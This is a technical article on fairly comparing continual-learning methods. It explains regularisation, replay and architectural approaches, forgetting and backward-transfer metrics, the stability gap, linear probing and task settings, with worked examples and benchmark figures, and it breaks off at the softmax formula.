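# How to compare continual-learning methods fairly: forgetting measures, replay settings and the joint-training oracle

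## Continual learning and its three kinds of method

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives in a sequence, with limited or no access to earlier data. Some authors call it lifelong or incremental learning. Most neural networks instead train on a full dataset that is available from the start, shuffled and repeated many times. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019) lists situations where this isn't possible. The model's owner may have deleted the original data or lost the right to use it. A small device may lack the storage to keep everything it records, or the computing power to retrain from scratch. Companies that still have all their data tend to retrain from scratch every so often, despite the large computing bill, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

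Researchers usually study continual learning by splitting a familiar dataset into tasks. For instance, the benchmark Split MNIST divides MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. The network trains on these pairs one after another. Images from earlier pairs are no longer available, but the final test covers all five pairs. Some benchmarks also supply a task label at test time that identifies which pair an image comes from, so the network only has to distinguish between two digits, when it might otherwise have to distinguish among all ten.

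### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

When a network trains on one task and then on another, its accuracy on the earlier task usually collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. At each training step, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on the current examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The calculation leaves out the earlier task, so the weights drift away from the values that worked for that task.

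In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers expected training on a new task to cause only mild forgetting of older ones, because the effects of many small updates might mostly cancel out. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data made simple networks forget drastically. The same network can learn both the old and new tasks if training mixes examples of the two, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

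Stability is the ability to keep performing old tasks, and plasticity is the ability to learn new ones. They conflict because whatever holds the weights in place also hinders new learning. Average accuracy can hide which of them a method lacks, since a network with 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network with the reverse scores. Long task sequences also bring loss of plasticity, in which earlier training leaves a network less and less able to learn. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a 2026 paper, counts a drop on an old problem as a failure of stability only when new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful.

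### The goal, and why nobody can calculate it

The aim is a single set of weights $\theta$ with the lowest total loss over all $T$ tasks seen so far:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $D_t$ is the distribution from which the examples of task $t$ come, $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows with the error. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all examples the task could produce. Ordinary training can't compute this average exactly, so it uses the average over a training set instead. This works for the current task, but the training sets for earlier tasks are gone, so $T-1$ of the $T$ terms can't be estimated this way. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute catastrophic forgetting to this missing data.

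The three kinds of method handle the missing loss terms for earlier tasks differently. A regularisation method replaces them with a penalty on changes to the network. A replay method estimates them from a few saved or generated examples. An architectural method gives tasks their own weights, so training on a new task doesn't change the loss on old ones. Many published methods combine these ideas, and surveys classify them differently.

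### The two reference runs

Naive sequential training learns the tasks in order, starting each from the weights left by the previous one, and does nothing to prevent forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, describe it as the customary lower target. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, split Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into ten tasks of 20 classes and supplied the task label at test time. Naive sequential training ended with a typical average accuracy of 21.30%, where guessing would give 5%. Other methods can score lower, so it is a reference point rather than a strict lower bound. On the deepest network in the survey, it reached 20.82%, while HAT, an architectural method that learns which units to reserve for each task, fell to 8.06%.

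The joint-training oracle is a reference model trained on the data of all tasks together, deliberately breaking the rule that earlier data is unavailable. Researchers also call it the upper bound, the offline model or the multi-task model. It reached 55.70% on the same Tiny ImageNet benchmark. Bagus and Gepperth (2021), in *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning*, point out that nobody has formally proven it to be an upper bound, and Hess and colleagues dispute the assumption that perfect stability and plasticity would be enough to match its performance.

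Readers often judge a method by how much of the distance from the naive run to the oracle it covers, but the scores of both runs can change. Elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method, scored 42.43% on this benchmark, which is 61% of the way from the naive run to the oracle. When De Lange and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, the method's score was almost the same, at 42.09%. But the naive run rose to 29.23% and the oracle to 61.43%, so the method covered only 40% of the distance.

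### Regularisation: elastic weight consolidation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which looks for a solution to a new task B close to the solution already found for an old task A. Such a solution probably exists because a large network usually has many weight settings that solve a task equally well.

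The procedure starts with ordinary training on task A, which ends at the weights $\theta^*_A$. While the data of task A is still available, the program then calculates an importance value $F_i$ for every weight $i$. This value is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, and it measures how strongly the network's output probabilities react to a small change in that weight:

$$F_i=\frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{x\in D_A}\sum_{y}p(y|x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

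In this formula $D_A$ is the training set of task A and $p(y|x)$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta^*_A$, assigns to class $y$ for input $x$. The program can now delete the data. It keeps the old weights and the importance values, and trains on task B with an extra term in the loss. With $\Delta_i=\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}$ for the distance that weight $i$ has moved from its old value, the whole loss is

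$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

The penalty term acts like a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. Suppose the overall strength $\lambda$ is 100. Moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.5 adds 50 to the loss, while moving a weight of importance 0.01 the same distance adds 0.125, so training on task B can change that second weight almost freely. For a third task, the program can add another penalty or merge the penalties into one, because a sum of quadratic terms is itself quadratic.

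Bayes' rule justifies the formula. Given both datasets, the probability of a set of weights depends on how well they fit B and on how probable they already were after A. The probability distribution over weights given A therefore contains all the information from A that matters. That distribution is too complicated to store, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$, whose width for each weight comes from $F_i$. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which gives the penalty.

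Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of the digit images in its own fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved task A much better but left the network too little freedom to learn task B properly. With EWC, the network retained A and learned B. The paper also found a weakness in the Fisher values that EWC uses to measure importance. The researchers disturbed the weights of a network trained on an Atari game only in directions that these values marked as irrelevant. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell as much as it did under disturbances that the values marked as merely tolerable. EWC therefore protects some weights too little.

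Implementations also differ, and papers seldom describe them. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways to calculate $F_i$ on Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two image classes each, with the task label given. Exact calculation gave 84.91% accuracy in 972 seconds of training. A shortcut that squares the summed gradient of a whole batch, probably the most common version in the literature, gave 83.38% in 667 seconds. Without EWC, the network reached 69.53% in 627 seconds. On Split MNIST, the shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version, so copying $\lambda$ from another paper can make EWC look worse than it is.

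Other regularisation methods penalise changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights. Learning without Forgetting records the old network's outputs on the new task's inputs, then trains the new network to keep producing similar outputs. This works well when the tasks resemble each other.

### Replay: mixing in old examples

Plain experience replay keeps a small buffer of past examples, called exemplars. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*. At each step the program takes a batch of 10 examples from the current task, draws 10 more at random from the buffer, and makes one ordinary weight update on all 20. It then decides which of the new examples, if any, to store. This is often done by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer.

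Replay adds the loss on the buffer to the loss on the current task, which estimates the goal formula's missing terms from a sample. If the buffer held all earlier data, replay would amount to joint training, as *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay*, a 2023 paper, notes. Replay can also work well with a much smaller buffer. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, a 2018 paper, game-playing agents trained on 900 million frames forgot only slightly more with a buffer of 5 million frames than with one of 450 million.

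Chaudhry and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, into tasks of five classes and let each method see every training example once. Replay with one exemplar per class had an average accuracy 15 points higher than both naive sequential training and EWC, and with 13 exemplars per class it was about 28 points higher. On Tiny ImageNet, De Lange and colleagues found that EWC scored 42.43% and their basic replay baseline 37.31%, although replay had 4,500 exemplars, about 22 per class. Both experiments supplied the task label, but they differed in dataset, network and tuning, and De Lange and colleagues allowed up to 70 passes over each task instead of one. Neither result shows that replay or regularisation is better in general.

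### Architecture: freezing old weights and adding new ones

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) presented the clearest case of an architectural method in *Progressive Neural Networks*. Training on the first task uses an ordinary network, which they call a column. When the second task arrives, the program freezes every weight in that column and adds a new column with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and, through lateral connections, from the corresponding layer of every older column. For layer $i$ of column $k$ the activations are

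$$h_{k,i}=f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\;+\;W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1}\Big)$$

where $W$ holds the column's own weights, $U$ holds the lateral connections and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Training changes only $W$ and $U$ of the newest column, and no signal flows from new columns back into old ones. The output for an old task therefore stays exactly the same, and forgetting is zero by construction.

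A network that forgets nothing may still learn new tasks poorly. Rusu and colleagues measured new learning separately, by comparing learning on a new game with that of a single column trained only on that game. On variants of the video game Pong, two-column progressive networks averaged 209% of this baseline, and ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained network averaged 181%. On a set of Atari games, the two methods were nearly equal, at 132% and 133% respectively.

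The number of lateral connections in a progressive network grows quadratically with the number of tasks, because every pair of columns needs its own set. Ten tasks require 45 sets per layer, and twenty require 190. Rusu and colleagues shrank these connections with small adapter layers, but *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, a robotics paper from November 2026, still treats their quadratic growth as a problem to solve. The network also needs the task label at test time to select the right column.

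PackNet avoids the growth by dividing up a fixed-size network. For each task, it trains the free weights, removes the least important ones, then retrains and freezes the rest. The removed weights are available for later tasks. PackNet led the Tiny ImageNet comparison with 49.13% and zero forgetting. Each new task gets only a fraction of the network, so PackNet typically learns new tasks less well than other methods. Eventually, no free weights remain.

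### What each method consumes

De Lange and colleagues also recorded time and storage, which matter when comparing the methods' accuracies. PackNet ranked first, but its lead depends on task labels. iCaRL, a replay method that classifies an image by the nearest class average of its exemplars, came second with 47.27%. That was 0.37 points ahead of the 46.90% scored by Memory Aware Synapses, a relative of EWC that bases each weight's importance on the size of the network's output. However, iCaRL stored raw images and took about five times as long to train and about 24 times as long to classify test images as Memory Aware Synapses. The times depend heavily on the implementation, but the difference in what the two methods store does not.

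The table compares the resource requirements of the methods described above and the two reference runs. "Stored weights" are those a method keeps in addition to one copy of the network.

| Method | Stored data | Stored weights | Extra passes | Task label at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | None | None | None | Not required |
| EWC (regularisation) | None | Two values per weight: old value and importance | One pass over each task's data, or a sample of it, when the task ends | Not required, but weight penalties often fail when the network must tell classes of different tasks apart |
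| Plain experience replay | Buffer of exemplars | None | One buffer batch for every current batch | Not required |
| Progressive networks (architectural) | None | One column per task, plus lateral connections | Forward passes through all older columns, in training and at test time | Required |
| PackNet (architectural) | None | One bit per weight for each task | A second round of training after the removal of weights | Required |
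| Joint-training oracle | All data of all tasks | None | Training on all earlier data | Not required |

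## How forgetting is calculated

Researchers usually test a continual-learning model after each task and record the results in an accuracy matrix. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defined the version in common use. Its entry $R_{i,j}$ is the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Each row gives the accuracies of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and each column shows how accuracy on one task changes during training. The diagonal entry $R_{j,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after the model has learned it. Forgetting measures use only the diagonal and the entries below it.

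Take two invented methods, A and B, that learn the same three tasks:

| After training on | A: task 1 | A: task 2 | A: task 3 | B: task 1 | B: task 2 | B: task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | | | 95 | | |
| Task 2 | 70 | 94 | | 93 | 60 | |
| Task 3 | 55 | 72 | 93 | 92 | 59 | 58 |

Method A learns every task well but then forgets much of what it learned. Method B forgets almost nothing but learns tasks 2 and 3 poorly, as EWC does when its penalty is too strong.

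### Six figures from one matrix

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}$$

For A this is (55 + 72 + 93) / 3 = 73.3.

Average incremental accuracy comes from Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*. They tested the model after each stage on all the classes it had learned so far, then averaged the results over the stages. When all tasks have the same number of test images, the formula is

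$$\text{AIA}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_{k,j}\Big)$$

The three stages of A average 95, 82 and 73.3, which gives 83.4.

Backward transfer is the average change in a task's accuracy between the moment the model has just learned it and the end of the sequence. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato leave out the last task, because no training follows it:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\big)$$

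Method A loses 40 points on task 1 and 22 on task 2, so its backward transfer is −31. A positive value would mean that later training improved performance on the earlier tasks.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure the drop from the best accuracy that the model had on a task at any earlier stage:

$$\text{F}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le i\le T-1}R_{i,j}-R_{T,j}\Big)$$

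In A's matrix, the score on each task was highest just after the model had learned it, so forgetting is 31, the earlier figure with the opposite sign.

Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, $\text{LA}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_j R_{j,j}$. It measures plasticity, and for A it is 94.

Intransigence, also from Chaudhry and colleagues, is the shortfall from the joint-training oracle on a newly learned task. For task $j$ the reference $R^*_j$ is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of tasks 1 to $j$ together, and the average over tasks is

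$$\text{I}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(R^*_j-R_{j,j}\big)$$

If the oracle reaches 95 on each new task, A falls short by 0, 1 and 2 points, an average of 1. This average depends on how the researchers train the oracle, but a different oracle would shift it by the same amount for A and B. Intransigence therefore ranks methods in the same order as learning accuracy, as long as they all share one oracle.

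| Figure | Better when | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | Higher | 73.3 | 69.7 |
| Average incremental accuracy | Higher | 83.4 | 80.4 |
| Backward transfer | Higher | −31 | −2 |
| Forgetting from the best earlier accuracy | Lower | 31 | 2 |
| Learning accuracy | Higher | 94 | 71 |
| Average intransigence | Lower | 1 | 24 |

### Why low forgetting can go with low accuracy

Three of these figures obey an exact identity. The final accuracy on a task equals its accuracy just after learning plus the change since then. Averaging the first part over all $T$ tasks gives learning accuracy. The changes add up to $(T-1)$ times backward transfer, since the change for the last task is zero. Hence

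$$\text{ACC}=\text{LA}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

For A this gives 94 − (2/3) × 31 = 73.3, and for B 71 − (2/3) × 2 = 69.7. Forgetting lowers A's final accuracy by 19.3 points more than B's, but A gained 23 points more when it learned the tasks. Ranking the two by forgetting would put B first, even though its final accuracy is lower.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases et al., 2018) reports the same pattern on 20 tasks, each of which rotates the MNIST digits by a different angle. Naive sequential training had a learning accuracy of 58.8% and ended at 53.4%, a loss of 5.4 points. EWC had a learning accuracy of 78.4% and ended at 58.0%, a loss of 20.4 points. Naive training therefore looks far better on forgetting, even though EWC, which was designed to prevent forgetting, ended with higher accuracy.

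The mismatch was even larger on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with one alphabet per task. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), a replay method that uses its exemplars to block updates that would harm old tasks, had the best backward transfer, at +14.2 points. But its final accuracy was 18.0%, against 75.2% for the paper's own replay method, whose backward transfer was +6.1 points. GEM's learning accuracy was only 3.9%, so later training could hardly reduce its accuracy on old tasks.

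Riemer and colleagues average the change over all tasks, including the last one, so final accuracy in their tables equals learning accuracy plus backward transfer. Their convention would give A a backward transfer of −20.7 instead of −31. The two conventions' results differ by a third with three tasks but only 5% with twenty.

Readers can also use the identity to calculate learning accuracy when a paper doesn't report it. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato varied the number of training passes in their experiments with rotated digits, they gave only final accuracy and backward transfer for each setting. With one pass over each task's data, naive training ended at 53% with a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, it ended at 43% with −40 points. Learning accuracy must therefore have risen from about 61% to 81%, so the extra passes taught each task better but left more accuracy to lose. EWC's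 backward transfer instead improved from −19 points to −11, so naive training forgot less than EWC with one pass and far more with five.

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls this problem a floor effect, since a method that never learned a task can't forget much of it. To avoid it, the paper sets a competence threshold, reports what share of tasks reached it during their own training, and calculates a normalised drop for those tasks only. The threshold matters more than the normalisation. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) divides each drop by the accuracy just after learning, and by that measure A still loses 32.8% and B only 2.4%. But with a threshold of 80%, A learned all three tasks and B learned one.

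On very long sequences, a network that has lost its plasticity can have near-zero backward transfer while its accuracy is close to chance. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a case on MNIST.

### The accuracy that counts as the starting point

Backward transfer measures the change from a task's accuracy just after learning, while Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best earlier accuracy. In their example, a model's accuracy on task 1 is 70% after the first task, 80% after the second, 60% after the third and 50% after the fourth. The loss is 20 points by backward transfer and 30 by their formula, because training on task 2 improved accuracy on task 1. As *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) points out, forgetting measured from the best accuracy is never smaller than the loss under backward transfer, since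 the best accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy just after learning.

Papers also disagree on whether to include the final checkpoint when finding the best accuracy on a task. Suppose accuracy is 60% just after learning, 70% one stage later and 75% at the end, so backward transfer is +15. The formula of Chaudhry and colleagues, which *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) also uses, excludes the final checkpoint and gives a forgetting of −5. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes it, so its formula gives 0 and can never give a negative value. When forgetting is averaged over tasks, improvements on some tasks can therefore cancel losses on others under the first formula but not the second.

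Papers use "forgetting" for more than one formula. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) cites Chaudhry and colleagues for average forgetting, but it measures the drop from a task's accuracy just after it was learned, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed.

This choice affects replay methods most, because training on exemplars can improve accuracy on a task after the task has ended, especially if that accuracy started low. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues raise this as an objection to backward transfer in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020). The choice makes no difference for progressive networks and PackNet, whose forgetting is zero by construction.

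Taking the maximum accuracy across checkpoints tends to overstate forgetting, because test accuracy fluctuates and the highest value is likely to be high partly by chance. Even if a model's true ability on a task never changes, its measured forgetting will be positive on average and will grow with the number of checkpoints.

Forgetting scores are also distorted when the model receives no task label and must choose among all the classes it has seen, because the choice gets harder with every task. On Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks of five classes, a program that guesses at random among the classes seen so far scores 20% on task 1 after the first stage and 1% after the last. If forgetting is measured as the drop from the best earlier accuracy, the program forgets 19 points on task 1, although it never learned anything.

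Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, advise against the usual forgetting measure for online continual learning. They use cumulative forgetting instead. For each stage $k$, it compares the final model's accuracy with that of earlier checkpoints on the test images of tasks 1 to $k$, allowing every model only the classes of those tasks as answers. On Split CIFAR-100, the usual measure showed high forgetting that grew with every task, while cumulative forgetting showed that most of the replay methods had improved on earlier classes. The researchers think the networks were undertrained because each image arrived only once, for three training passes, so later training could still improve accuracy on old classes.

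### The last stage or an average over stages

Final average accuracy weights all tasks equally, but average incremental accuracy gives earlier tasks more weight. Task 1 counts at every stage, and at the first stage it is the only task. With three tasks, task 1 carries 61% of the total weight, task 2 carries 28% and task 3 carries 11%. With ten tasks, the first carries 29% and the last 1%. A method that protects its first task and learns later ones poorly therefore does better on average incremental accuracy than on final accuracy. In the example above, A's lead over B shrinks from 3.7 points to 3.1.

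An average over stages describes the quality of a model's answers better than the last row does if the model is in use throughout the sequence. It also reflects damage that later training repairs. The earlier rows matter little for a model released only after the last task.

### The stability gap

All the measures so far rely on tests at the end of each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had suggested testing more often, which adds rows to the matrix, and De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested after every training step, using 1,000 test images per task. They found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply just after a task switch and then recovers partly or fully. They named this temporary drop the stability gap.

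Their main example is experience replay on Split MiniImageNet, which has 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks, without task labels at test time. The tests at task ends gave a final average accuracy of 32.9% and a forgetting of 32.3 points. To capture what happened in between, the researchers took the lowest accuracy on each old task at any step after the model had learned it, and averaged these values. This average minimum accuracy was 0.5%, below the 1% that guessing among 100 classes would give. They also combined it with the accuracy on the newest task:

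$$\text{WC-ACC}=\frac{1}{T}R_{T,T}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{min-ACC}$$

This worst-case accuracy can't exceed final average accuracy, and here it was 4.1%.

Both figures depend on how often the model is tested. The average minimum accuracy was 1.4% with a test every 10 steps, 3.1% with a test every 100 steps and 3.6% with a test every 1,000 steps. Minimum accuracies from two papers are comparable only if they were measured at the same test interval.

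The gap also appeared with EWC, Learning without Forgetting and GEM, with and without task labels. It grew when the researchers made successive tasks differ more by increasing the rotation between three versions of MNIST.

The stability gap appears even when the model can train on all the old data. In *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two random halves with the same ten classes, trained a network on one half, then continued training on both halves together. Accuracy fell from 89% to 74%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 65% to 38%, and the networks needed about 3,500 to 4,500 steps to return reliably to their earlier level. When they continued on the second half alone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell further, to 20%. Missing data therefore makes the gap deeper but can't be its only cause. They also found that the loss stayed low along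 a straight line between the weights before and after the second phase, but ordinary training took a different and worse path.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same drop in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents trained on three pole-balancing tasks that differed only in how the program encoded the pole's state, and they kept training on all earlier tasks as new ones arrived. The researchers tested them every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task, in 50 runs per algorithm. All four algorithms showed a sharp drop on earlier tasks after at least one task switch.

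How much the gap should count in a ranking depends on how the model is used. It matters for a robot that acts while it learns. If the owner trains a copy offline and deploys it only after checking it, no one uses the weakened model.

### Linear probing

A network can fail a test on an old task even though it still calculates everything needed to solve it. In a typical image classifier, most layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into class scores. If training on a new task only shuffled the order of the features, accuracy with the old final layer would collapse, even though the features would still contain the same information.

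Linear probing measures how much information about an old task a network's features retain. The researcher freezes the network, trains a new linear layer on its features with labelled data from the old task, and tests the result. This takes little compute because the frozen network has to process the training images only once. Hess and colleagues store the features from that pass and train the new layer on them. The drop in probed accuracy between two checkpoints is called representation forgetting. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) applied this measure to standard benchmarks.

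CIFAR-100 was split into ten tasks, and the methods were given the task label. The table shows accuracy on task 1 after all ten tasks. All methods had scored about 82% on task 1 just after learning it.

| Method | Whole model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 exemplars per class | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 exemplars per class | 61.3 | 76.0 |

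Replay with five exemplars per class beats naive training by 31.3 points when the whole model is tested but by only 9.4 points under the probe, so much of replay's benefit here comes from keeping the final layer matched to the features. Both tests rank the methods in the same order in this table, but the order differed between tests when the networks saw each example only once. In that case, naive training had lower whole-model accuracy on task 1 than the smaller replay buffer (12.2% against 27.3%) but higher probe accuracy (39.8% against 36.0%).

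After naive training, a network four times as wide scored only 0.4 points higher on task 1 in whole-model accuracy, but 5.7 points higher in probed accuracy.

Probed accuracy measures how well the model would do if someone retrained its last layer on old data. The continual learner no longer has that data, so it could not achieve this score by itself. Probed accuracy is therefore useful for finding where a method fails, but unsuitable as the only basis for a ranking.

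Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues applied several of these measures to the same models in a comparison of nine replay methods on Split CIFAR-100, with 2,000 exemplars and no task labels. The table shows four of the methods. "All steps" is the average accuracy over every training step, a finer version of average incremental accuracy. The probe here trains on data from all 20 tasks.

| Method | Final accuracy | All steps | Worst-case accuracy | Linear probe |
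|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 28.2 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 44.9 |
| Replay with Learning without Forgetting | 30.4 | 39.2 | 15.3 | 44.4 |
| MIR, which replays the examples that the next update would harm most | 29.4 | 33.1 | 11.6 | 43.4 |
| SCR, which trains images of the same class to have similar features | 28.3 | 42.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 |

Of the nine methods, SCR had the highest worst-case accuracy and the highest average accuracy over all steps, but the second-lowest probed accuracy. Its final accuracy was about the same as plain replay's. It drew 118 exemplars for each update while the others drew 10, so its good early results may come more from that setting than from its training rule. Plain replay's probed accuracy was 44.9%, close to the 45.8% of a reference network trained on the same images in random order, but its final accuracy was 7.1 points lower than the reference network's.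 The remaining weakness of these methods is mostly in the last layer.

### ContinualDrive: four measurement choices on the same models

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) introduces the ContinualDrive benchmark, which shows how such choices change the conclusions drawn about a single set of trained models. The benchmark tests planners, programs that use a map and the positions of nearby road users to choose a path for the car. The team starts with a planner that represents the deployed model and updates it on one group of recorded driving scenarios after another. There are seven groups, such as waiting for a pedestrian or standing in traffic.

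The study used two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and four ways of updating them:

- training all weights;
- training only adapters, which are small added modules, with the rest of the network frozen;
- training adapters with replay;
- training adapters while removing the parts of each update that would interfere most with earlier groups.

Each combination ran three times, twice with the groups in one order and different random seeds, and once with the order reversed. This gave 24 core runs of 32,420 weight updates each. The four measurement choices are the type of driving test, the reference checkpoint, the way of combining stages, and the order and seed of the training stream.

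In an open-loop driving test, the planner proposes a path from a recorded situation, and the error is the path's average distance in metres from the one the recorded driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner steers a simulated car for 20 seconds, so each decision changes the situation it faces next. The final PlanTF model had a lower open-loop error than the deployed one in 6 of 12 runs, but a worse closed-loop score in all 12. Four of the six runs with lower open-loop error used the reverse order, which ended on a group already in PlanTF's original training data, and the other two used replay. Open-loop error was still good at detecting models that had broken down completely, and it ranked the PlanTF runs in much the same order as the closed-loop score, but it couldn't show whether an update had improved on the deployed model.

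For the reference checkpoint, the team extended the identity between learning accuracy and backward transfer by subtracting the deployed model's scores. With seven groups it becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{fin}}=\Delta_{\text{end}}+\frac{6}{7}\,\text{BWT}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{fin}}$ is the final model's change from the deployed model, and $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ is the average change on each group just after the planner trains on it. The deployed model's closed-loop score was 0.528. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ was −0.130, backward transfer was −0.007 (statistically indistinguishable from zero), and $\Delta_{\text{fin}}$ was −0.135. Reporting backward transfer alone would have made it look as if the planner forgot nothing, because backward transfer measures only changes after each group is learned, and most of the loss had already occurred by then.

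Averages can also hide changes in individual scenarios. In the comparisons used to calculate that backward transfer, PlanTF later failed 116 scenarios that it had passed just after training on their group, and passed 117 that it had failed at that point.

The ranking of two ways to update Diffusion Planner depended on how the stages were combined. At the final checkpoint, training all weights gave a closed-loop score 0.220 higher than training only adapters. Averaged over all stages, training all weights scored 0.054 lower, although this reversal was of borderline significance. Adapter-only training had done well until the last scenario group, standing in traffic, cut its score by 0.468.

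An average over only the groups seen so far also depends on the training order, because the order determines which groups are included at each stage. By this measure, adapter-only training of Diffusion Planner had an average open-loop error of 5.41 metres in the forward order and 2.90 metres in reverse. Averaging over all seven groups at every stage gave 4.78 and 4.76 metres, which removed almost all of the difference.

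The order of the training groups changed the benefit of replay far more than the random seed did. Adding replay to Diffusion Planner's adapters raised the final closed-loop score by 0.510 and 0.460 in the two forward runs but by only 0.011 in reverse order. In the forward order, the group that caused the damage came last, when the replay buffer already held examples from six other groups. In reverse order it came first, when the buffer was still empty, so the adapters broke down both with and without replay, and training on the later groups repaired both versions.

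These reversals show that a verdict can depend on the measurement, but not how often it does. The closed-loop figures come from 56 scenarios, too few to detect small changes reliably. One verdict, that no core run measurably beat the deployed model in closed loop, held under all four choices. The team retested the final models of eight runs on a larger set of 630 scenarios, and all of them scored below the deployed model. Models trained jointly on all seven groups did not beat the deployed model's closed-loop score either, though the team tested them only on the original 56 scenarios.

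## How the task setting changes the ranking

The same sequence of tasks can produce very different accuracies depending on what the model has to output at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) describes task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental learning. Researchers can run any series of clearly separated tasks in all three settings, so Split MNIST results from two papers may measure different abilities.

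### What the model must output

Split MNIST presents the digits in five pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

| Setting | What the model receives at test time | Question it must answer | Output units | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Image and task label | Is this the first or the second digit of the given pair? | Two for each task | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | Image | Is this the first or the second digit of some pair (even or odd)? | Two, shared by all tasks | 50% |
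| Class-incremental | Image | Which of the ten digits is this? | Ten | 10% |

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) expresses the settings as functions. If $x$ is the image, $c$ its task and $y$ its class within that task, the model learns $(x,c)\to y$ in task-incremental learning, $x\to y$ in domain-incremental learning and $x\to(c,y)$ in class-incremental learning. Only class-incremental learning requires the model to work out which task an image came from.

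A task label allows the network to have a separate output head, a group of output units, for each task. The layers below the heads usually serve all tasks. The network converts the score $z_o$ of each output unit into a probability with the softmax function:

$$p(o|x)=\frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_{j\in\text{active}}e^{z_j}}$$

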